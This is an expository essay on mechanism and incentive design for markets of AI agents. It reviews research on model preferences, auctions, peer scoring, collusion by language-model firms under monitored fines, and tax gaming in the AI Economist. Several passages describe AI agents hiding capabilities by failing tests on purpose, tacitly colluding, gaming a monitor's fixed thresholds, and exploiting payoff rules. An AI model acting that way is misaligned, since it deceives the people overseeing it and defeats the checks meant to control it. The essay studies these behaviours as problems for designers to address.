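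*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the principle to long-term relationships. An agent's behaviour today can affect its permissions tomorrow, so the prospect of more freedom can be a reward. But the designer still commits in advance to how each possible history will change the rules. For example, a marketplace could announce that an agent will get a higher spending limit after a hundred honest transactions and lose it after a fraudulent one. If the marketplace later discovers an unforeseen kind of fraud and writes a new rule to stop it, that rule wasn't part of the original mechanism, and the proof that honesty was best doesn't cover agents that anticipated the change.

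## Can a designer manage without knowing the agents' types?

A seller with one item and one possible buyer must set a price. If the buyer's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, the best price is 10, which earns 5 on average. If the value is instead spread evenly between 0 and 8, the item never sells at 10, and the seller should have asked for 4. The mediator who sells Erika's piano needs similar knowledge, because refusing every trade with a gap below 1/4 is best only when both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A classical designer therefore starts with a list of possible types and a probability for each.

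Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the designer has a probability for everything an AI agent might want or be able to do. The agents may disagree about how likely something is, as long as they don't rule out anything the designer thinks possible. The designer's list of possible types has to be complete, though, and the mechanism doesn't provide for a type that is missing from it.

A seller of houses can estimate such probabilities from past sales. Past data is less useful for AI agents, since their preferences come from training and a developer may retrain a model before anyone has seen much of its behaviour. The same model may also choose differently when told to make a million dollars than when told to be careful, so Bergemann and colleagues treat preferences as conditional on the prompt. In practice the designer would need a separate set of probabilities for each kind of prompt.

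### Do language models have stable preferences?

A designer only needs an agent's choices to be consistent, so that the designer can predict how the agent will respond to a payoff. The agent doesn't have to want things as people do. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent, because no set of scores for the three options could produce those choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that such cycles become rarer as models grow. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models also chose more decisively, and their choices varied less when the same comparison was put differently.

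*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models. If a model has one ranking and applies it with random error, and it picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for random error to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

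Assuming that a model switches at random between several rankings often predicted its choices better. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1 for one model and almost 5 for another, compared with about 2.6 in data from people. Some models also needed several rankings to explain their answers to factual questions, such as which isotope has the longer half-life, so the inconsistency isn't always about values. It is still a problem for a designer, because an agent that switches between rankings has, in effect, a new type in each conversation, and the type it shows in a test may differ from the one it shows in deployment.

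Other studies from 2026 found that measured preferences depend on how the question is put:

- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the scenario around the choice moved some models by more than 20 percentage points and barely moved others.
- *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) measured how much weight models give to other people's payoffs. The results changed with the prompt and the order of the options, and on average they had no detectable link to how the models played games by default.
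- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models further on collections of opinions to see how their own stated opinions moved. In most cases, reversing the order of the answers reversed the direction of the measured change.

People's moral judgements also shift with wording and order, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether the effect is larger in models. Economists routinely design markets for inconsistent people, but a designer who can't tell which way an update has moved an agent's preferences has little basis for assigning probabilities to those preferences.

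Even stable preferences may not work as incentives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was judged best. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred what they wrote 76.8 per cent of the time when they were simply urged to try hard. The work got worse when success would benefit a harmful cause.

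A designer who offers a model, in a prompt, what it says it prefers may therefore see no change in its behaviour. Rewards in training, by contrast, make the rewarded behaviour more frequent whether or not the model values anything. The experiment casts doubt on promises made to a model after training, which include many of the payments proposed for markets of AI agents.

### A strong agent that poses as a weak one

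Capabilities are easier to learn about than preferences, because an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. Bergemann and colleagues ask what a designer can do with this one-sided evidence. Their model has the same form as the mill example, where the right amount of wheat is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 tonne and an agent with bias b wants b tonnes more, but the agent also has a capability c, the largest order it can place. The owner tests the agent and then caps its purchases.

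If the owner knows that the bias is 0.3, the best cap is 0.7. The cap takes effect whenever the agent wants more than 0.7, which happens when the right amount is above 0.4. In those weeks the right amount averages 0.7, so that is the best fixed amount to buy. In general the best cap for a known agent is

$$\bar a(c) = \min\{c,\ 1 - b(c)\}$$

where b(c) is the bias of an agent with capability c. Suppose there are two agents, a weaker one with a capability of 0.8 and a stronger one with a capability of 1. Bias might rise with capability, following 0.4c − 0.1, or fall with it, following 0.5 − 0.4c.

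| Capability | Bias if it rises | Best cap | Bias if it falls | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If bias rises with ability, the stronger agent should get the tighter cap, but it can deliberately fail the harder test questions, be taken for the weaker agent, and buy up to 0.78 tonnes instead of 0.7. If bias falls with ability, the stronger agent has no reason to hide its ability, because its cap is 0.9 tonnes if it shows its full ability and only 0.8 if it doesn't. The weaker agent would also like the 0.9 cap, but it can't pass the test.

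Bergemann and colleagues prove that an owner who sets caps does just as well without knowing each agent's capability if and only if the best cap never falls as capability rises. This condition holds if bias always falls with capability. If bias always rises with capability, testing is useless, and the owner can do no better than set the same cap for everyone. If bias rises over some range and falls over another, the owner should give the same cap to agents in the middle and a looser one to those that prove themselves very capable.

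The loss from being unable to tell the agents apart can be small. Suppose bias rises and the two agents are equally likely. An owner who could see their capabilities would have an average loss, measured by squared error, of 0.0441. With the best common cap, about 0.737, the loss is 0.0445. If the owner naively offers caps of 0.7 and 0.78 and the stronger agent poses as the weaker, the loss is 0.0450. With no cap, it is 0.0531. Most of the benefit comes from having a cap, and knowing the agents' capabilities would reduce the loss by only about another 1 per cent.

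The owner still needs to know how bias varies with capability, which nobody has measured in these terms for real AI systems. If the owner believes that bias falls with capability when it actually rises, the strongest agent gets a cap of 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the owner's loss with that agent increases from 0.054 to 0.063. The relationship could change with each new generation of models.

When capability reveals nothing, the owner can sometimes manage with less. Suppose every agent can place any order and claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that, as long as no agent is too biased, a single cap is at least as good as any menu of permission sets:

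$$\bar a^* = 1 - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}$$

If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average squared bias is 0.05 and the cap is about 0.776. The owner needs to know only the average squared bias to set the cap.

### Rules that don't depend on the details

The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that mechanisms should rely less on what designers suppose participants know about one another. The second-price auction meets this standard because honest bidding is best whatever a bidder believes about the others. The seller who promises to enter half of each declared value as a bid does not meet it, since half is the right fraction only when there are two bidders with evenly spread values.

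*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) examines what a designer must do for a mechanism to work whatever the agents believe. In many cases, such a mechanism must make honesty each agent's best response whatever the others' types, provided the others are honest too. Economists call this *ex post* incentive compatibility, because an agent that later learned everyone's type would not regret having told the truth.

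Suppose two agents bid for a dataset, and each has inspected a different half. The dataset is worth an agent's own finding plus half of the other's. The seller gives it to the agent that reports the higher finding and charges that agent one and a half times the other's report. If the findings are 10 and 6, the first agent gets a dataset worth 13 and pays 9. Had its finding been 5, the dataset would have been worth only 8 to it, so it would have been better off losing than paying 9. It never needs to guess how likely each finding is. But the rule isn't strategy-proof, because if the second agent reports 9 instead of 6, the first pays 13.5 for a dataset worth 13. The seller doesn't need to know any probabilities either, but it must know how much each agent's finding matters to the other.

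This approach fails when each agent's private information has several dimensions and its payoff depends on what the others know. Philippe Jehiel and co-authors showed in 2006 that almost the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive-compatible in such settings are those that always choose the same outcome. Payments have to make each agent indifferent between two outcomes at the point where the rule switches from one to the other, and with several dimensions, a switching point that works for one agent rarely works for another. An AI agent's type has several dimensions because it combines preferences, capabilities and information. The result doesn't apply if each agent's payoff depends only on its own information, so rules like the second-price auction are still available in that case.

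### Unknown actions and a share of the gold

A designer may also not know everything an agent can do, and this ignorance drives the patch cycle. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied an employer who knows some of the actions a worker can take and judges each contract by the worst result that any unknown actions could produce. If the employer doesn't randomize among contracts, the best one pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

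In the goldmine example, hard work brings a good find worth 2,000 two thirds of the time and a poor one worth 500 otherwise, an average of 1,500. If hard work costs the miner 20 and shirking costs him nothing, a bonus of 100 for a good find leaves him with about 47 on average from working hard. Now suppose he knows a trick the owner has never heard of. It takes no effort and brings a good find half the time, but otherwise it floods the mine and yields nothing. The trick earns him 50 on average, so he uses it, and the owner's average profit falls from 1,433 to 950.

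If the owner had offered a tenth of the gold instead, the miner would net 130 from hard work and only 100 from the trick. This share also guarantees the owner a minimum, even against tricks that nobody has imagined. The miner can always get 130 by working hard, so he will do something else only if it pays him at least 130. His tenth of the gold is then at least 130 on average, so the gold is worth at least 1,300 and the owner keeps at least 1,170. The same reasoning guarantees only about 887 under the bonus. In exchange for this protection, the owner keeps less when there is no trick, 1,350 under the share instead of 1,433 under the bonus.

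This rule comes closer than the other robust rules to removing the need for a list of offences, because the miner can gain only by making the owner richer. But the owner must be able to measure everything that matters. The rule offers no protection if the miner can tamper with the scales or neglect the tunnel props without reducing today's gold.

*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that the employer can usually guarantee itself a higher payoff by drawing the worker's share at random. No single unforeseen action is the worst for the employer at every share, so the worst case is less bad when the share is random. This helps only if the employer believes that the actions available to the worker don't depend on which share is drawn.

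Some designers let participants reveal the relevant information as they go along. Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter whose author develops electricity markets, criticises Bergemann and colleagues for giving the designer fixed beliefs and proposes markets that discover prices from bids. In a trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington state, thermostats and water heaters in more than a hundred households bid for power for a year. When demand was too high, the price rose and some devices waited. Nobody had to know in advance how much each household valued a warm house. According to the newsletter, households on this plan saved 27 per cent on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent. But these devices weren't looking for ways to exploit the market, and the price could correct only a shortage that the market measured. Raising the price in the next round of bidding also wouldn't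 undo harm that an AI agent had already done, such as leaking a password.

### Paying agents for what they reveal about each other

Robust mechanisms try to do without agents' beliefs about one another, but Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 how much a designer can gain by exploiting those beliefs. If bidders' values tend to rise and fall together, a bidder with a high value expects its rivals to have high values too. The seller can attach a side bet on the rivals' bids to each value a bidder might declare, and set the side bets so that honest bidders expect to break even on them. A bidder who understates its value gets a side bet meant for someone with different beliefs and expects to lose. If the stakes are large enough, lying never pays. The seller can then also charge for entry until bidders gain nothing on average, even though private information would normally let them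 keep some of the gains.

Bergemann and colleagues adapt the idea to AI agents. Their two-agent example can be illustrated with software inspection. Two agents inspect a patch that has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, neither finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one of them does, and each is equally likely to be the one. The designer wants to release the patch only if it is sound, but both agents prefer release either way, so the agent that finds a fault has an incentive not to report it.

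An agent that finds nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing too. An agent that finds a fault is certain that the other found nothing. The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it accordingly:

| Own report | Other reports nothing | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault found | 1 | −1 |

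An agent that has found a fault expects a reward of 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. An agent that has found nothing expects 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for inventing a fault. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. Without ever inspecting the patch, the designer then adjusts the rewards to cancel what each agent would gain from a release, and bans every action except the one the reports call for.

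Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with two or more agents, this method can implement any policy the agents are able to carry out, as long as no two types of the same agent hold the same beliefs about the others. In their model, agents can make any report, so the result holds even when agents conceal capabilities. The designer may have to multiply the scores until they outweigh the largest gain from lying.

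Economists distrust the result because it requires the designer to know so much about what each type believes. Suppose an agent that finds a fault thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other agent found one too, and the designer had assumed a different chance. The agent then expects a score of 0.60 for reporting the fault and 0.64 for hiding it, so the scores reward the concealment they were meant to prevent.

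The stakes can also become absurdly high. If an agent could gain 10 by lying, the designer in this example would have to multiply the scores by 45. If the two types had almost the same beliefs, say a 67 and a 68 per cent chance that the other agent found nothing, the multiplier would be 50,000. Human bidders would refuse such bets or be unable to pay when they lost. AI agents can't go bankrupt in training, but a tiny mistake about their beliefs would also be multiplied by 50,000. The economist Zvika Neeman further objected in 2004 that the method works only if beliefs reveal preferences, but two agents can expect exactly the same of others and still want different things.

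Agents can also collude to raise their scores. If both always report that they found nothing, each earns 7/9 every time, while honest reporting earns each 2/3 on average. Either could earn more by reporting a fault while the other reports nothing, so colluding requires some trust, but agents that inspect patches together every day could sustain it.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reduces what the designer has to know. A separate language model, the expert, predicts one agent's answer to a question before and after seeing a second agent's answer. The more the second agent's answer improves the prediction, the larger that agent's reward. The expert supplies the probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs. In one test, training on these rewards restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through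 malicious training, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. A small model that instead judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

Their first proof assumes that all the models start from the same beliefs, an assumption they call unrealistic. A second proof drops this assumption and shows that honesty is close to a best response when there are many experts and many agents, drawn from the same varied population. An agent that tailors a lie to one expert's beliefs then gains little from the other experts. Such variety may be hard to arrange when a few companies train most of the leading models. The method also rewards agents for reporting what they believe even when those beliefs are wrong, and models trained on the same data may share mistakes.

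### One bidder or two?

When programs bid in a market, an owner can open a second account or run another copy of an agent, so the designer may not know how many separate participants there are. The number of identities an agent controls is then part of its type, and an agent that uses several can undermine even a mechanism that needs no information about preferences.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders state what each combination is worth to them, and the seller picks the allocation x* with the highest total value. Each winner pays the loss it causes the others:

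$$p_i = \max_{x} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*)$$

The first sum is the most the other bidders could have had without bidder i, and the second is what they get when i takes part. After paying, bidder i is left with the total value of the allocation to everyone, minus an amount that its own bid can't change. It therefore wants that total to be as high as possible, and an honest bid lets the seller achieve that. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* proves this in a few lines but warns that the calculation becomes unmanageable with many items; twenty items can form more than a million combinations.

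Suppose two items are for sale. One bidder values each at 5, and a rival values the pair at 8 but either item alone at nothing. The first bidder wins both items, which are worth 10 to it in total. It pays 8, the value the rival would have received if the first bidder had not taken part, and so gains 2.

Now the first bidder enters under two identities, each bidding 5 for a different item. Without the first identity, the others' total value would be at most 8, reached if the rival got the pair. With it, their total is 5, the value of the second identity's item. The first identity pays the difference, 3, and so does the second. The bidder gets both items for 6 instead of 8.

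The bidder can do even better by exaggerating. If each identity bids 8, neither appears to cost the others anything, because the remaining identity's bid alone matches the rival's value for the pair. Both items are then free. Exaggeration is risky, since against a rival who valued the pair at 15, the two identities would pay 14 for items worth 10 to the bidder. But if the rival valued the pair at 12, the bidder would win both items for 8, even though the rival values them more.

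Makoto Yokoo and co-authors analysed this strategy in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (2004) and proved that no combinatorial auction can both make false names unprofitable and always give the items to those who value them most. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a later result that, under reasonable conditions, any auction of m items that makes false names unprofitable achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value in the worst case. That limit is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine.

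The worst case doesn't always arise. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names can't help a bidder under VCG if each additional item is worth less to the other bidders, taken together, than the one before. Identical items usually satisfy this condition. The rival who wants only the pair violates the condition, because it values the first item at nothing and the second at 8. AI agents that need a processor, memory and a dataset at the same time would violate it too.

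*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a more elaborate trick, in which bidders enter under several names, wait for the result and then withdraw some of their bids. False names also weaken peer scoring, because an owner who secretly controls both software inspectors can make them agree on every report.

A marketplace could charge for each additional identity. In the example, the fee would have to exceed 8 to deter a bidder whose two identities could get both items free, and a fee that high would also keep out an honest newcomer who wanted a single item worth 5. The alternative is to check who controls each account and ban duplicates. That is an enforced prohibition, and owners can look for ways around it, such as paying someone else to bid for them.

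## What happened when AI agents faced redesigned incentives

Researchers have tested redesigned incentives on AI agents in simulated markets, auctions, tax systems and social dilemmas. Some designs change only the rewards for ordinary actions. Others depend on software that looks for misconduct and punishes it.

### Two firms, two products and three sets of rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues compared a written ban with enforced fines in a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. The firms can't message each other. Each sees up to 30 past rounds of quantities, prices, market shares and profits, keeps its own notes, and has instructions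 to maximise its long-run profit.

The set-up replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and co-authors, in which a product's price was 100 minus half its total output. If each firm plays its best response to the other, it makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices are then 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. This division would be tacit collusion, and it lasts only if each firm expects the other to retaliate, because either could gain another 200 in the next round by also making 20 units of its rival's product.

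The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and each of the other two, giving six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each set of rules, for 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no governance. In the second, each firm's prompt included a notice that prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing up the products and restricting output. The notice warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it.

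In the third condition, the governance graph's monitoring program, the Oracle, watched for four signals:

- Both firms change their quantities sharply in the same direction from one round to the next.
- The firms' quantities of a product stay unusually close together for several rounds.
- One firm has too large a share of a product's sales.
- A firm concentrates too much of its output on one product.

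The Oracle applies fixed numerical thresholds and doesn't use a language model, so a firm can't persuade it to drop a case. The first sanction is a warning without a fine. If the evidence continues, the firm pays 35 per cent of the round's profit, then 75 per cent, then 100 per cent, with a minimum of 200. As a last resort, the Oracle suspends the firm from the market for a few rounds. A firm that recovers for two rounds earns a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level. At the start of every round, both firms receive a notice that gives the kinds of behaviour being monitored, each firm's standing and advice on how to recover.

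With the figures above, a colluding firm earns 1,800, only 356 more than it would by competing. A fine of 35 per cent of its earnings takes 630. The fine therefore deters collusion if the firm pays it every round, but not if the firm pays it in fewer than 56 per cent of rounds. At the top rate, fines in about 20 per cent of rounds would be enough to make competing more profitable.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run by how far it departed from competition. Under competition, a firm would devote 64 per cent of its output to its cheap product. If that share reaches about 84 per cent, specialisation alone puts the run in the worst grade. The table shows the share of runs in each grade.

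| Collusion | No governance | Written ban | Monitored fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban did little overall, and its effect varied from model to model. On a scale where mild collusion scores 1 and severe collusion 4, the averages were:

| Pairing | No governance | Written ban | Monitored fines |
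|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Two copies of Grok-4 Fast colluded noticeably less under the ban, while two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more. With 15 runs in each cell, some of this may be chance. The notice describes how to divide a market, so it may also have given GPT-5 Mini the idea. The fines reduced collusion in all six pairings.

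They did so through constant policing. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the evidence hadn't lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and spent 24. The Controller sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and in those runs the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. If the threat of a fine had deterred firms from the start, the Controller would have imposed few fines. Firms mostly seem to have learned from being warned and fined.

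*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its simulated market, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a pair trades at the midpoint once the buyer's price reaches the seller's. Regulatory oversight made language-model sellers less likely to collude. Mixing different models in a group of sellers didn't reliably prevent collusion here or in the Cournot market.

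### Why the fines worked is less clear

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions don't restrain agents under pressure to optimise, but changed incentives do. However, the fines also enforce a prohibition, with the Oracle's four signals as its list of offences, so the experiment compares a stated rule with an enforced one. It didn't test software that simply blocked lopsided quantities without fines, or payoffs that made collusion unattractive without a detector.

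The monitored firms also received much more information. The ban was the same text every round, while the notices changed with the firm's record and urged it to diversify. A firm could have followed this advice even if it had never been charged a fine. A condition with the notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

The fines may not explain the whole effect. A fine set as a fixed share of profit doesn't change which quantities earn a firm the most in that round. A firm that keeps 65 per cent of its profit still benefits from making that profit as large as possible, and a firm that keeps nothing has no immediate reason to prefer one quantity to another. Only the prospect of a lower fine later gives either firm a reason to diversify. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid more than 3,000 in penalties by round 25 and faced a rate of 100 per cent, yet it had not had a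 clean round since its last offence, while its rival was in good standing.

The researchers also tuned the institution before the main experiment. They piloted a set of candidate designs, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tried the best ones on a second family of models. They then fixed the design and collected new data, so the result isn't just luck. But it shows what a system of fines can do after its designers have adjusted it to this market, and a new market would need new adjustments.

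More seriously, the detector and the grading scale measure nearly the same things. The Oracle penalises concentration and specialisation, and the grades depend on both. Firms that learn to avoid the Oracle's signals will therefore get better grades whether or not their customers benefit.

Even without the fines, customers may not have been harmed. Lin and co-authors found that firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This would count as severe collusion on the grading scale. But total output of each product is then 85, which lowers its price to 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3. Although the firms have divided the market, each earns about 1,438 a round, slightly less than under competition. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that average profits fell from 79,829 to 66,815 per run under the fines, which suggests that some ungoverned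 firms were profiting from collusion. The fines themselves may account for part of that fall.

The lenient recovery threshold may also have let some collusion through. Two firms that split each product 77 to 23 can meet it, even though the grading scale would rate them as strongly collusive. This could help explain why 24.4 per cent of the monitored runs ended in strong or severe collusion, although other checks may have caught such firms.

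The firms in the experiment also had little chance to find such gaps, because every run began afresh and the models could adapt only by rereading the market's history and their own notes. Nobody trained them over many runs to earn as much as possible under the fines, which is how an agent would discover the nearest unblocked strategy. The experiment therefore barely tests the gaming of fixed thresholds that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn about. It shows that an enforced ban can work much better than a stated one, at least for a while, but not whether agents would eventually find a way around the ban and make another patch necessary.

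### Learning to bid under two payment rules

Auctions offer a cleaner test of payoffs because the seller can change the price rule and leave everything else the same. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two bidding programs compete a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. Bids ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each program used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps an estimate of each bid's long-run value. The program usually chose the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random. After each auction, it learned only whether it had won.

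In a single auction, both bidders should bid 0.95, whether the winner pays its own bid (a first-price auction) or the loser's (a second-price auction). Banchio and Skrzypacz ran the experiment 1,000 times under each rule. The seller's revenue averaged 0.95 in the second-price auctions but 0.24 in the first-price auctions.

The programs had no plan to collude and no memory of each other's past bids. Suppose both are bidding 0.20 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. One of them tries 0.25, wins every auction and earns 0.75. The other starts losing and experiments until it also bids 0.25. Now both earn 0.375, less than the 0.40 they earned at 0.20, so eventually both return to 0.20.

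In a second-price auction, a program that beats a rival's bid of 0.20 earns 0.80 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so it has no reason to stay just above the rival. If one program later bids low, the other doesn't need to lower its own bid, because the price it pays has already fallen. In a first-price auction, it would lower its bid to pay as little as possible, which helps both programs end up bidding low again.

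Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether the programs find the competitive outcome more easily under a strategy-proof rule, where a single bid is best whatever the rival does. Strategy-proofness was not the main cause, because the programs also bid competitively when the winner paid slightly more than the losing bid, and under that rule no single bid is always best. Collusion is still possible under the second-price rule. When Banchio and Skrzypacz altered the programs to try low bids more often, bids fell below the competitive level under both rules.

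They also found a remedy that keeps the first-price rule. If the seller announces the lowest bid that would have won, each program can calculate what every other bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. For example, after the rival has moved to 0.25, a program can calculate that 0.20 would have lost, so it stops overvaluing it. Revenue rises almost to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

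These results came from changing the price rule or the information that bidders receive. The seller didn't need to define collusion, detect it or fine anyone, so the experiment is better evidence for redesigning payoffs than the Cournot market is. However, the bidders were much simpler and could only submit a number.

The result may also depend on how the bidders learn. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that it comes entirely from Q-learning. Bidding systems on large advertising platforms mainly solve a different problem, spreading a fixed budget over many auctions, so the advice to sellers could be misleading. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) likewise links the low revenue to particular versions of Q-learning in which both bidders learn the same way.

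Other learners can collude in second-price auctions, so Vickrey's warning about collusion applies to learning programs too. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes regret-minimising agents that end up tacitly colluding to some extent, so the seller earns less than from honest bids. This can happen when the bidders' values differ. A bidder that values the item at 6 and always loses to one that values it at 10 gains nothing by bidding 6 instead of 3, so it has no incentive to raise its bid back to 6. The same paper proves that if agents can pay one another, the owner with the highest value can gain by using payments to influence the others.

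Language models pose a different difficulty because they have to understand the rules from a description. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds that auction formats rank in the same order with language-model bidders as with people. A format that helps people bid well may therefore help language models too. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) claims in its subtitle that simple interfaces steer such agents. It compares a sealed second-price auction with a clock auction, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. A bidder who values the item at 30 should leave when the price passes 30, which is easier to see than the reason for bidding 30 in a sealed auction. The study also rewords the sealed auction's rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" determined by the other bids. Neither the clock nor the new wording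 changes the payoffs, but a language model has to work out the payoffs before they can guide its bids.

### Agents that learned to time their income

A tax system is harder to design than an auction because the government wants people both to work and to share what they earn. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small economy in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income, with some agents earning more per house than others. A separate program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

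The agents learned by trial and error to maximise what their after-tax income was worth to them, minus the effort of earning it. At the same time, the planner learned to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. It could see the agents' incomes and trades but not their skills. Its taxes scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, equality rose by 47 per cent and productivity fell by 11 per cent.

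The agents also learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low income. For example, if the tax takes half of the first 100 earned in each period and a fifth of anything above that, an agent that earns 100 in each of two periods pays 100 in total. An agent that earns 200 in one period and nothing in the next pays 50 on the first 100 and 20 on the second, or 70 in total. Zheng and colleagues saw this behaviour under both their own planner and the Saez formula, and attribute it to the lower rates that both set on some higher incomes.

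The agents found a weakness in the payoff rule itself, as sceptics of redesigned payoffs would expect, without breaking any rule or hiding anything. A designer could remove this weakness by taxing each agent's average income over all ten periods, without defining or banning tax avoidance. But that would be another patch, and the agents might respond to it in some new way.

The planner still outperformed the alternatives while the agents were gaming its taxes. Because it had trained alongside them, it set rates that already accounted for the gaming, whereas a government that publishes a fixed schedule discovers unexpected responses only afterwards. But the planner and the agents needed 400 million steps of simulated experience together, and a real designer can't run an economy that many times to see what people will do.

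The journal version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller gains over the Saez formula in one of its main settings: 12 per cent on the balance of equality and productivity, and 8 per cent on a measure of total welfare. It also distinguishes tax gaming (earning income at convenient times) from tax evasion (failing to report it). The agents couldn't evade taxes because the planner saw every coin they earned, so the experiment tests a payoff rule under perfect detection.

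*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the planner's advantage depends on how the planner defines welfare and on agents having no responses beyond the actions in the model. In the 2020 experiments with people, for example, some participants fenced others off from the wood and stone, a tactic the AI agents hadn't learned. The planner's taxes still balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula did, but were no longer clearly better.

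Later simulations replace these agents with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), up to 100 agents with assigned personas respond to a language-model planner, whose taxes come close to those of the Saez formula. When the agents could vote, majorities sometimes exploited minorities. The agents can't trade, so the simulation leaves out some of the ways people respond to a tax. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses language models as taxpayers and adjusts the rates as they react. A 2025 study by Lazebnik and Shami gave agents more room to misbehave. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) reports that tax evasion and informal work emerged in that study without being programmed in, even though the enforcement system was also learning. When agents can hide income, the designer has to detect offences as well as set a good tax schedule.

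### Contracts, mediators and reputations

The planner could impose its taxes on everyone. On an open platform, agents with different owners may instead need rules that let them make cooperation worthwhile for one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such arrangements on six language models in social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In its version of that game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Without any of the arrangements, an agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

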